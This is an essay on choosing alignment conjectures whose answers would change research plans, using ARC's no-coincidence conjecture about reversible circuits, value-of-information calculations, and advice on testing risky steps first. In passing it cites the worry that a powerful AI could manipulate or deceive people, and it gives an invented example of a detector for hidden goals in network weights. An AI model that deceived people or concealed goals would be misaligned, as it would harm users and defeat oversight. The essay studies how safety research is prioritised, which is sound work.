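# Designing alignment conjectures whose proof or refutation would each change research strategy

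## What does it mean for a conjecture to decide a research strategy?

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Some of its research programmes depend on a belief that can be stated as a mathematical conjecture, so a proof or refutation would bear on whether the work should continue. Few research groups have said in advance which theorem would make them change course. The clearest case comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which published its no-coincidence conjecture in 2025. The conjecture is roughly that whenever a circuit has a certain extremely unlikely property, there is a short, checkable sign of the structure behind it. ARC wrote in *A computational no-coincidence principle* that it would like to know if the conjecture is false, since a refutation might weaken its belief that neural networks are explainable and might lead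 it "to pivot to a new research direction".

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) interest in circuits comes from its work on AI safety. Machine-learning systems can behave as if they had goals, but their developers struggle to understand or control those goals, and a powerful system could do harm by manipulating or deceiving people. ARC therefore wants to explain a network's behaviour by analysing the computation inside it, in a form that a computer can use even if no human can read it.

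A research agenda has a goal, a plan for reaching it and assumptions on which the plan depends. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned as its executive director in 2026, sets out all three in *returning to arc*. The goal is to detect and correct misalignment. The plan is to find mechanistic explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to train it better. The assumptions are what Christiano calls "two big bets": that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He thinks such explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable.

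If any one of these bets is false, much of the reason to pursue the agenda disappears. The no-coincidence conjecture is a formal version, in a restricted setting, of the bet that explanations exist. Many related questions are interesting but would not affect the agenda. For example, ARC's post opens with the question of whether every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. Mathematicians believe so but cannot prove it. A proof would advance number theory but probably wouldn't change ARC's research.

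### Cruxes and two-sided conjectures

Alignment researchers often call a question of this kind a crux, meaning that its answer would change what a person believes or does about some larger question. The usage owes much to "double crux", a method for handling disagreements that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches. In CFAR's account, two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim B, about which they also disagree, such that either would change their mind about A if they found they were wrong about B. For example, if they disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms, B might be that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes. If both accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", they can work on their disagreement about A by investigating B.

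Duncan Sabien, who wrote that account, also wrote a version for CFAR's handbook, in which the aim is for both people to agree on the same if-then statements, whether or not they resolve the argument. In *Double Crux*, Sabien notes that the technique has not been formally studied, and that a pair may settle B conclusively only for one of them to find that their belief in A has not changed. Similarly, a research group that says it would change strategy if a conjecture were refuted is predicting its own behaviour, and may be wrong.

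In a double crux, each answer also changes only one side's mind. Someone who believes A because of B will change their mind on learning that B is false, but if B is true, it is their opponent who has to reconsider. Similarly, if a team already acts on a conjecture, a refutation would upset its plans, while a proof might only justify continuing with them.

A conjecture is two-sided if its proof and its refutation would each lead researchers to change what they do, and one-sided if only one of them would. The examples in the table are invented.

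| Which answer would change the plan? | Kind of conjecture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Two-sided | A team divides its time between exact and approximate checks on a network. A proof that fast exact checks exist would end the approximate work, and a refutation would end the exact work. |
| Only proof | One-sided | A lab relies on monitoring because it doubts that any training method can guarantee honesty. A proof that one can would start a new project. |
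| Only refutation | One-sided | A team is building a detector on the assumption that every hidden goal leaves a trace in a network's weights. A refutation would stop the work. |
| Neither | Merely interesting | A team wonders whether its one-minute test could in principle take half a minute, and will run the test regardless. |

Which row a conjecture belongs in depends on whose plans are being considered. ARC reports that only some of the researchers it has talked to share its intuition about explanations. A proof that did not change ARC's plans could still bring some of the doubters into the research, so a conjecture that is one-sided for an organisation can be two-sided for the field around it.

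Cryptographers sometimes write out what would follow if their own conjecture were true or false. *EFI Pairs Without One-Way Puzzles* (2026), a paper about whether one cryptographic tool can exist without another, does this in a proposition headed "Consequences of each answer". If the paper's conjecture holds, its separation between the tools no longer needs a restriction on how an attacker may query the system. If the conjecture fails, the same chain of reductions, run backwards, carries a hypothetical attack into a standard setting. This is good practice and probably the nearest thing to a template. But both consequences are mathematical, and the conjecture would be two-sided only if somebody also worked on something different in each case.

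### Circuits, certificates and heuristic arguments

ARC's conjecture belongs to complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem. Any discussion of the conjecture uses a few terms from that field.

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) that turns input bits into output bits. For example, a circuit can check whether at least two of three inputs are 1 by using three AND gates to test the three pairs and two OR gates to combine the results. We can also use circuits to state Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. ARC describes a circuit that takes five numbers k, p, q, a and b, and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and the product ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture is then the claim that, across a family of such circuits, one for each size of k, every k above 1 has some p and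 q for which the output is 1 for all a and b above 1.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. For an input of 100 bits, n² is 10,000, while the number of possible settings of those bits, 2ⁿ, is about 10³⁰, too many to try one by one.

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" does. "Does this circuit ever output 1?" is in NP, because an input on which it outputs 1 is a certificate. "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" is in coNP, because one input that produces a 1 proves the "no". Proving the "yes" looks much harder, because the obvious way is to run the circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs. If NP and coNP were equal, every "yes" to this question would also have a short certificate. Most complexity theorists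 expect the classes to differ. ARC describes its conjecture as related to, but much weaker than, the claim that they are equal.

The algorithm that does the checking is a verifier, and ARC calls the extra text that helps it an advice string, written π. For the claim that 91 is not prime, π could be the number 7. The verifier divides 91 by 7, gets 13 and accepts, regardless of how the 7 was found. Complexity theorists normally use "advice" differently. In *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026), for instance, a single advice string serves all circuits of a given length. ARC's π is closer to a certificate because it can be different for every circuit.

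A heuristic argument makes a mathematical claim plausible without proving it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate the idea with the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Working out the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is extraordinarily difficult, so the argument treats the two events as independent and multiplies:

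1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln² N

That gives roughly N/ln² N twin pairs below N, a number that grows without limit.

Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the method predicts about one twin pair, but there are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. The more serious danger is a connection between the numbers that nobody has noticed yet. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts just as many pairs of primes, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent and don't change the conclusion, but without a proof, no one can rule out a correction that would overturn it.

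A proof verifier produces no answer about a statement until somebody supplies a proof or a disproof. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that always returns a best guess based on the arguments so far, and revises it when it gets a better argument. ARC sees the verifier in its conjecture as a step towards that. This verifier would accept a π that gives good evidence of structure, and it could be wrong about some random circuits, but not too many.

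### How a conjecture can end

"Proved or refuted" leaves out several endings, and they differ in how much they give a researcher to act on.

Proof is the tidiest outcome, but it can establish a fact long before anyone understands why it is true. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a precise limit on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every deduction. Number theorists could rely on the result at once, but working out why the argument succeeds is a separate task. Alpöge expects that the argument can be simplified a great deal.

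A refutation may come with an explicit counterexample. The conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n ≥ 0 holds from n = 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 41 × 41. Similarly, a claim that no algorithm can do something is refuted by a single algorithm that does it. The exponential time hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats every such bound, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

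Other refutations show that a counterexample exists without producing it. The function li(x) is a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, the estimate never falls below the true count for any x up to 10¹⁹, but has been proved to do so near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. A research group can study an explicit counterexample, which may suggest a repair, but a bare existence proof gives the group much less to work with.

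A conjecture may also be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that those axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, about the possible sizes of infinite sets. ARC thinks its own conjecture, if true, is probably independent, because it expects that nobody could rule out some circuit having the unlikely property by chance. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works. So even if the conjecture is true, it may never be proved, and anyone planning around it has to decide what weaker evidence to accept.

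Other results are conditional, which means they settle a question only if some other conjecture holds. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows, for example, that ARC's conjecture implies a stronger version of itself under a plausible extra assumption. A conditional result is of little use if its assumption turns out to be false. Complexity theorists had proved many theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Those theorems are still valid, but Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the refutation makes their hypothesis false. They no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard, though the problems may be. A group that had reorganised itself around such a theorem would have had to reconsider in October 2026.

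Last, a conjecture may not be settled in time to inform a decision. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), reported that the proven upper bound on the gap between infinitely many pairs of primes fell from 246 to 240, then 212, then 186, between 31 August and 3 September 2026. The twin prime conjecture, which requires a bound of 2, was still open at the end of that week. Unlike number theorists, ARC has a deadline, since *returning to arc* puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete at about 10 per cent. Christiano also thinks that if the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A conjecture that takes five years to settle is little help with a decision on that schedule.

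## How can one work out what an answer would be worth?

To work out how much an answer would help, decision theorists compare two expected payoffs. One belongs to a person who learns the answer and then picks the best plan, and the other to a person who has to pick now. The difference is the value of information:

value = expected payoff of the best plan chosen after the answer − expected payoff of the best plan chosen now

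Ronald Howard set out the value of information for decision analysts in *Information Value Theory* (1966). A year later, the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that the expected value of an answer is never negative when the answer costs nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Health economists now use the calculation to choose research projects. When a health service with a fixed budget funds the wrong treatment, patients lose health, so analysts can estimate the value of evidence that might correct the choice (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, 2020).

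In Good's proof, someone who chooses now must use one plan whatever the truth is, while someone who waits for a free answer can use a different plan for each answer, or the same plan for all of them if that is best. Waiting therefore can't lower the expected payoff. Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero only if every answer leads to the same choice or the person is already certain what the answer will be.

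### A worked example

Suppose a group is deciding what to do for the next few years. One agenda depends on a single assumption, which the group gives a probability of 0.5. The payoffs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Payoff if the belief is true | Payoff if it is false | Expected payoff now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the agenda | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Leave it for another | 30 | 60 | 45 |
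| Hedge between the two | 70 | 45 | 57.5 |

If the group has to choose now, it should hedge, which has an expected payoff of 57.5. If it could learn the answer first, it would commit after a proof and get 100, or leave after a refutation and get 60. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the expected payoff would be 80, and learning the answer is worth 80 − 57.5 = 22.5.

Averaging what each answer would add gives the same figure. A proof moves the group from 70 to 100, a gain of 30, and a refutation moves it from 45 to 60, a gain of 15, so the average gain is 22.5. Both gains are positive, so the conjecture is two-sided for this group.

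If the group can't hedge, perhaps because it is one person who can't usefully work on two things at once, committing is the best plan, with an expected payoff of 50. A proof would change nothing, because the researcher would already be committed. A refutation would raise the payoff from 0 to 60, and it has a probability of one half, so the answer is worth 30. The conjecture is now one-sided, but its answer is worth more than before.

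This happens because a hedge already protects the group against being badly wrong, which leaves less for the answer to add. The researcher without a hedge is still worse off until the answer comes, with an expected payoff of 50 instead of 57.5. Ranking conjectures by whether they are two-sided would put these two cases in the wrong order, because two-sidedness guarantees that either answer would have some value but doesn't determine how much.

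### Why both answers can matter only if there is a third plan

The hedge was also what made the conjecture two-sided, and this is true in general. Suppose a group has only two plans, A and B, and A is at least as good as B now. Let p be the probability that the belief is true. Let a₁ and a₀ be the payoffs of A if the belief is true and if it is false, and b₁ and b₀ the payoffs of B. Then:

p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) ≥ 0

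If B were better under both answers, both brackets would be negative and the sum could not reach zero. So A must be at least as good as B under one of the answers, and the group would have no reason to switch if that answer turned out to be true. On a graph, each plan's expected payoff is a straight line in p, so if A's line is above B's somewhere in the middle, it can't be below B's at both ends.

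Both answers can change the group's choice only if it has one plan to adopt after a proof, another to adopt after a refutation, and a third that is best only while the answer is unknown. Skyrms graphs such a case with three acts, where the third is best when the probability of one result is 1/3 but not when either result is certain.

A hedge that only averages the other two plans can't have a higher expected payoff than the better of them. With its effort split equally between the agendas and half of each payoff, the group would receive 65 if the belief is true and 30 if it is false. Its expected payoff would be 47.5, which is less than the 50 from committing. Other proportions don't help, because a weighted average of 50 and 45 can't exceed 50.

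The hedge in the table has values of 70 and 45, which are higher than the straight average in both cases. Diminishing returns could produce figures like these. If researchers try the most promising ideas on an agenda first, half the effort may produce well over half the results.

Committing and leaving are equally good when p is 6/13, or about 0.46. At that point each is worth about 46.2, and so is any mixture of them. Unless a hedge is worth more than 46.2 there, it will not be the best plan at any probability. The hedge in the table is worth about 56.5 there.

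Some research agendas, by contrast, need twenty people to get anywhere and would achieve almost nothing with ten. Splitting a group of twenty is then worse than the average of committing everyone to one side or the other, so a sensible group picks one side. No conjecture about such an agenda can be two-sided for that group, however well it is stated, unless the group has some other plan that is best only under uncertainty. Whether a conjecture is two-sided therefore depends partly on how research effort turns into results.

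It also depends on what people already believe. The next table keeps the original payoffs, hedge included, and varies only the probability.

| Probability that the belief is true | Best plan now | Answers that would change the plan | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Leave | Proof only | 7 |
| 0.3 | Hedge | Both | 19.5 |
| 0.5 | Hedge | Both | 22.5 |
| 0.7 | Commit | Refutation only | 18 |
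| 0.9 | Commit | Refutation only | 6 |

The hedge is best for probabilities between about 0.27 and 0.6. Two researchers with the same options and aims can therefore disagree about whether a conjecture is two-sided because one gives it a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.9. The confident researcher would gain 60 units from a refutation but sees only a 0.1 chance of one, so the answer is worth only 6 units. Christiano is closer to that researcher than to the undecided one on whether good explanations exist.

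### Answers that change the scale of the work

A proof can change a group's plan even when it seems only to add confidence in the current work, because a plan includes the size of the effort as well as its direction. Suppose the hedge in the example is a team of five working on one agenda, with the rest of the budget held back, rather than a division between two agendas. With the same payoffs, a proof would lead the group to hire more people for that agenda, and a refutation would lead it to close the project. The conjecture is still two-sided because both answers change the plan, even though only the refutation changes its direction.

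A proof can also change how much testing a group does. Suppose a group has committed to an agenda but spends a fifth of its time looking for signs that the agenda's underlying assumption is false. Proving the assumption would let the group spend that time on the main work instead.

Almost any group can cheat by saying that it would "invest more" after good news, which makes every conjecture look two-sided. A group that means it should be able to name the posts it would fill, the money it would release or the tests it would stop. If a proof would only make people feel better about their existing plan, its value under the formula is zero, because payoffs depend on what people do.

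### Late, costly and partial answers

All these figures assume that the answer arrives before the group has to choose, and that it is free. Let q be the chance that it arrives in time. If it doesn't arrive, the group carries on with its best uninformed plan and gains nothing. The value is then:

q × value of the answer − cost of seeking it

With q at 0.2, the 22.5 falls to 4.5, before subtracting the loss from diverting effort to the search, which can easily be larger. If the search takes a tenth of the group's effort, and the group's payoff falls by a tenth as a result, the group loses 5.75 of its expected 57.5. That is more than the 4.5 it gains, so it would do better to let somebody else work on the conjecture.

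Using a single q also means assuming that a proof and a refutation are equally likely to arrive in time. That may not hold for ARC's conjecture, which ARC thinks is probably unprovable even if true. If only a refutation can arrive, with a chance of 0.2 when the conjecture is false, the value in the example drops to 0.5 × 0.2 × 15 = 1.5. If no refutation comes, that is weak evidence for the conjecture, raising its probability from 0.5 to about 0.56, which is not enough to make the group switch from the hedge.

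One can estimate q from how long past mathematical conjectures took to settle. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) collected 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The data were roughly consistent with a constant rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years. At that rate, a conjecture has about a 5 per cent chance of being settled within five years and about a 20 per cent chance within 22 years. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a slower rate from a similar list, with a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, it would take about 32 years to reach a 20 per cent chance.

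Neither figure is very reliable as a forecast for alignment. Conjectures settled within a few years seldom become famous enough for such a list, so both datasets probably make mathematics look slower than it is. Hisano and Sornette conclude that the data are too sparse, and the number of mathematicians has grown too much, for a meaningful estimate. They still gave a best guess of 41 per cent that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. (The problem is whether a computer can quickly find every solution that it can quickly check.) Nobody settled it by then, but that outcome is consistent with a 41 per cent forecast.

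Both datasets also predate AI systems that can do research mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026, AI models had solved over half of the First Proof problems, with varying amounts of human help. So q is probably much higher now than these historical rates imply.

Answers can be partial as well as late. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of learning every unknown, of learning one unknown, and of getting a particular set of data that only narrows the uncertainty. Even a proof may only shift the probability that an informal belief is true, because the formal statement can capture that belief imperfectly.

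In the example, suppose a result would move the group's probability from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. At 0.8 the group would commit and expect 80, and at 0.2 it would leave and expect 54. The average is 67, so the result is worth 9.5, less than half the value of a full answer. A result that moved the probability only to 0.55 or 0.45 would be worth nothing, because the hedge is the best choice at both.

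McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use "value of information" in a different sense, to mean the expected change in a forecaster's belief. They looked for questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters, wrote 75 questions and had eight forecasters rate them. A question scores well if a forecaster thinks its answer is reasonably likely to shift their estimate by a large amount. The best question in their main comparison would, on average, have removed about 6 per cent of a forecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best of the popular questions they took from forecasting websites.

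That is a good way to find cruxes about beliefs, but it can mislead a group choosing between plans. Suppose the group in the example starts at 0.8, and a result would move it to 0.95 or 0.65. The result would be informative by the forecasters' measure, but committing is the best plan at all three probabilities, so the group would not change its plan.

### Testing the riskiest step first

Scientists had been giving each other similar advice without the arithmetic. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) attributed the faster progress of some fields, such as molecular biology and high-energy physics, to the way their researchers worked. They list several hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, run it, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. Platt tested a theory by asking which experiment could disprove it, and an experiment by asking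 which hypothesis it could disprove.

One of Platt's examples is the question of whether certain particle reactions respect mirror symmetry. Three physicists thought of a crucial experiment over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and by 4 a.m. had seen that the symmetry fails. In the terms used above, q was close to 1 and the work took only one night, which is true of few conjectures.

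A two-sided conjecture resembles Platt's crucial experiment, except that it has to rule out plans rather than hypotheses. An experiment could eliminate three theories of how a network learns without changing an alignment team's work. Platt follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that science advances only by disproof, since a better explanation may always turn up later. Mathematics has an advantage here because a proof settles a conjecture for good, so a proof and a refutation can be equally conclusive.

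Platt also borrows a suggestion from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who noticed that scientists grow fond of the theories they propose and begin to bend the facts to suit them. Chamberlin's remedy was to work with several hypotheses at once. A research group can do the same with plans. If it has a reasonably well-developed second agenda, it can switch to that after a refutation, so it gains more by leaving the first. A group with no alternative can make little use of a refutation.

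The evidence for Platt's method is mainly a string of successes, and later critics objected that Platt idealised the fields he admired. The method's emphasis on speed has held up better. Platt wanted researchers to aim for a high degree of "information per unit time", and *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) arrives at nearly the same phrase from a different starting point.

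Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, considers projects with several parts that must all succeed. Doing the riskiest part first is better than starting with the easy parts, because work on those is mostly wasted if a hard part later fails. But the best order also depends on how long each part takes. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40 per cent chance. Starting with the easy task saves an expected 24 minutes, because there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails and the researcher can skip the hard one. Starting with the hard task saves an expected 18 minutes. If the hard task took two hours instead, it should come first.

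That calculation assumes that a researcher discovers a failure only at the end of a task. If failure can show itself at any moment, Steinhardt ranks tasks by a failure rate:

failure rate = −ln(chance of success) ÷ time

The easy task then has a rate of about 0.21 an hour and the hard one about 0.23, so the hard task narrowly ranks first. When the tasks are this close, their order can depend on a modelling assumption.

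For an alignment agenda the gap may be much wider. Suppose the agenda depends on a conjecture that has a 50 per cent chance of being false and would take five years to settle, while a one-month experiment has a 20 per cent chance of showing that the plan can't work. The conjecture is the bigger risk, but the experiment should come first because its failure rate is nearly twenty times as high. The comparison with Steinhardt's tasks isn't exact. A project can't succeed with a part unfinished, but an agenda can succeed without anyone proving the conjecture it depends on, which is another reason not to wait five years for a proof.

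In Steinhardt's examples, testing part of a project is valuable only if that part fails, because the researcher can then end the project and save time. If the part succeeds, the researcher carries on as planned. These tests are still worth doing, even though only one of the two results changes the plan.

Steinhardt reports making little progress for more than a year before adopting the approach, and completing a project about every four months afterward. This is one person's experience, and other habits changed at the same time. Somewhat broader evidence comes from *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how structural biology labs allocate their resources. It found that labs considered the value of exploring when they chose projects, and that their output and citations fell substantially in simulations without exploration. But an alignment group deciding whether to abandon its only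 agenda has hardly any past projects to learn from, unlike a structural biology lab.

### What if the numbers are guesses?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the payoffs. A group can't say its agenda is worth 100 if the belief is true, and it may assign the belief a probability of 0.5 only because its members disagree. A calculation with invented inputs can also make a decision look more careful than it was.

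A perfect reasoner could in principle work out whether a conjecture is true from the axioms, so someone who is unsure may only need to think harder. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem can apply even when the learning consists of pure thought, provided that people expect the thinking to improve their beliefs. Roughly, this means that if they somehow learned that they would end up giving the conjecture a probability of 0.8, they should be willing to give it 0.8 now.

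A group may be unable to give any single probability. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such beliefs, so even free evidence can seem worth avoiding. This is less of a worry for a complete answer, because someone who knows whether the belief is true can pick the best plan for that case and will do at least as well as before, whatever probability they started from. The problem arises mainly with partial evidence, which includes a theorem that only roughly matches the belief.

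Rough numbers are often good enough. Suppose the group in the example can say only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.55. Throughout that range, the hedge is the best plan, either answer would change that plan, and the value of a full answer is between 19.5 and about 23, so the group would waste time by arguing over the exact probability.

The payoffs of the hedge matter more. If they are 10 units lower in both cases, committing becomes the best plan, the conjecture is no longer two-sided, and the value of the answer rises to 30. If they are 10 units higher, the conjecture stays two-sided and the value falls to 12.5. So a modest error in one guess can change whether the conjecture counts as two-sided, while the value of the answer stays within a factor of about two and a half.

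That is tolerable if the aim is to rank conjectures, because their chances of a timely answer can differ by far more than that. Before costs, a conjecture worth 22.5 with a 20 per cent chance of an answer in time is worth 4.5, while one worth 30 with a 2 per cent chance is worth 0.6. The group would have to be wrong by a factor of more than seven to reverse the order. If both had the same chance, the difference between 22.5 and 30 would be well within the error of the guesses, and the group might as well choose the one that costs less to investigate.

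## What does ARC's no-coincidence conjecture say, and why in that form?

Mathematicians are often confident about statements that nobody has proved, and ARC's conjecture began as an attempt to make one source of that confidence precise. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) discusses the example of π, which mathematicians expect to be normal. This means that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence, so each digit makes up a tenth of the total, each pair a hundredth, and so on. But nobody can even rule out that all the digits of π are 0s and 1s beyond some point.

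Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits of π without revealing a bias. Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason, and that almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a clear bias within the first million digits. His claim that there would have to be a reason applies what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that there is always a reason behind what looks like an outrageous coincidence in mathematics.

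Sometimes the reason for an apparent coincidence is hard to see. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Number theorists can explain this by expanding the number as a series whose first two terms are 640320³ and 744 and whose other terms are tiny. A reason also needn't be a proof. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than those that leave 1. ARC points out that mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, although their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

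Some readers of ARC's post objected that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, replied that the no-coincidence principle doesn't apply to ordinary luck. Ten bits are enough to specify about 1,000 claims. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and none of those ten needs an explanation. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect even one like it by chance among all claims of the same length.

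### The exact statement

ARC needed a setting in which it could define both coincidences and reasons, and it chose Boolean circuits. The circuits in the conjecture take 3n bits, return 3n bits, and are reversible. This means no gate sends two different inputs to the same output, so the whole circuit permutes the 2³ⁿ possible strings.

A circuit C has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives C and an advice string π (unrelated to the number) and meets two requirements:

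- For every circuit C with the property, V accepts for some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts for no π.

The difficulty is in accepting all the circuits with the property while also rejecting the random circuits. An algorithm could meet the first requirement alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything.

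ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each. The wiring is random, and each gate applies a randomly chosen one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits to its three wires. ARC thinks these details probably don't matter much if the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

A poor choice of gates could still undermine the conjecture. The best-known reversible gate, the Toffoli gate, flips one bit if two others are both 1. A circuit built only from Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros input to itself, so it can never have the property, and a V that rejected everything would make the conjecture trivially true. Gates on only two bits would also fail, because they generate only a simple algebraic family of shuffles that don't look random, as *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) explains.

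### How unlikely is the property?

Suppose that a random reversible circuit behaves like a completely random shuffle of the 2³ⁿ strings. An input ending in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Each gives an output ending in n zeros with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, because n particular bits must all be 0. Call that a hit. The property requires every one of the 2²ⁿ inputs to miss, and the misses are nearly independent, so its probability is roughly:

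(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2⁻ⁿ × 2²ⁿ) = e^(−2ⁿ)

The middle step uses the fact that 1 − x is close to e^(−x) when x is small.

With n = 20, the circuit has 60 wires. About 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and on average about a million of them should produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none does is around 10^(−455,000). To apply Hilton's test, we also need to count the circuits. ARC's recipe uses 8,000 gates at this size and can produce fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits, so we shouldn't expect any of them to have the property by chance.

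Some circuits have the property anyway. The simplest passes every bit through a NOT gate, so any input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. A short π could describe why the property holds. ARC's recipe can produce such a circuit if the first layer flips every bit and the later gates leave the bits unchanged. With n = 20, the chance of drawing exactly that is about 10^(−37,000), vastly larger than the 10^(−455,000) chance that a random function has the property.

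So e^(−2ⁿ) estimates how often the property would occur in circuits without any relevant structure, rather than its real frequency among random circuits. Circuits without such structure would essentially never have the property, so a circuit that does have it should have some structure responsible for it. The conjecture is that a short string is always enough for V to detect that structure.

The estimate relies on an assumption from cryptography that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish one from a truly random permutation by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) shows that circuits with a depth of roughly n are pseudorandom if an older conjecture holds. Under that conjecture, a permutation built from reversible gates is pseudorandom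 once its outputs on any four inputs are close enough to independent. Gay and colleagues add that all known efficient attacks on ciphers fail once this condition is met.

Researchers have proved a weaker statement, that for any k inputs chosen in advance, the outputs of a deep enough random circuit look almost like k random strings. Gowers proved the first result of this kind in 1996. William He and Ryan O'Donnell need a depth of roughly n × k², ignoring logarithmic factors, and Gay and colleagues need roughly √n × k³ for gates arranged on a two-dimensional grid.

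Even k = 2 is enough to show that the property is rare in these circuits. The average number of hits is about 2ⁿ. If the outputs are nearly independent in pairs, the variance is also at most about 2ⁿ, and Chebyshev's inequality then limits the share of circuits with no hits to about 2⁻ⁿ, or one in a million for n = 20. This limit is far larger than e^(−2ⁿ), but it still makes the property rare, which the conjecture requires. According to Hilton, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, because the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

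### The versions that ARC rejected

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, after several attempts that turned out to be too easy or badly posed. It started with graphs made of three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. Such a graph will have around n^1.5 triangles, give or take n^0.75. A graph with more than n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε above zero, would be an outrageous coincidence, because one wouldn't expect any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have that many by luck.

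The no-coincidence claim for triangles is that a linear-time verifier, given short advice, can recognize that such a graph is unusual. The verifier is limited to linear time because in polynomial time it could count the triangles without advice. The claim is true. The number of triangles is the trace of a product of three matrices, one for each pair of groups. If there is a large excess of triangles after allowing for the average density of edges, at least one matrix must stretch some vector much further than a random matrix would, and that vector can serve as the advice.

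Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents. (The permanent of a grid of 0s and 1s is the number of ways to pick one 1 from each row so that no two share a column.) Although nobody knows an efficient way to compute permanents, ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to make the principle interesting. It moved on to circuits, which can express many other mathematical statements.

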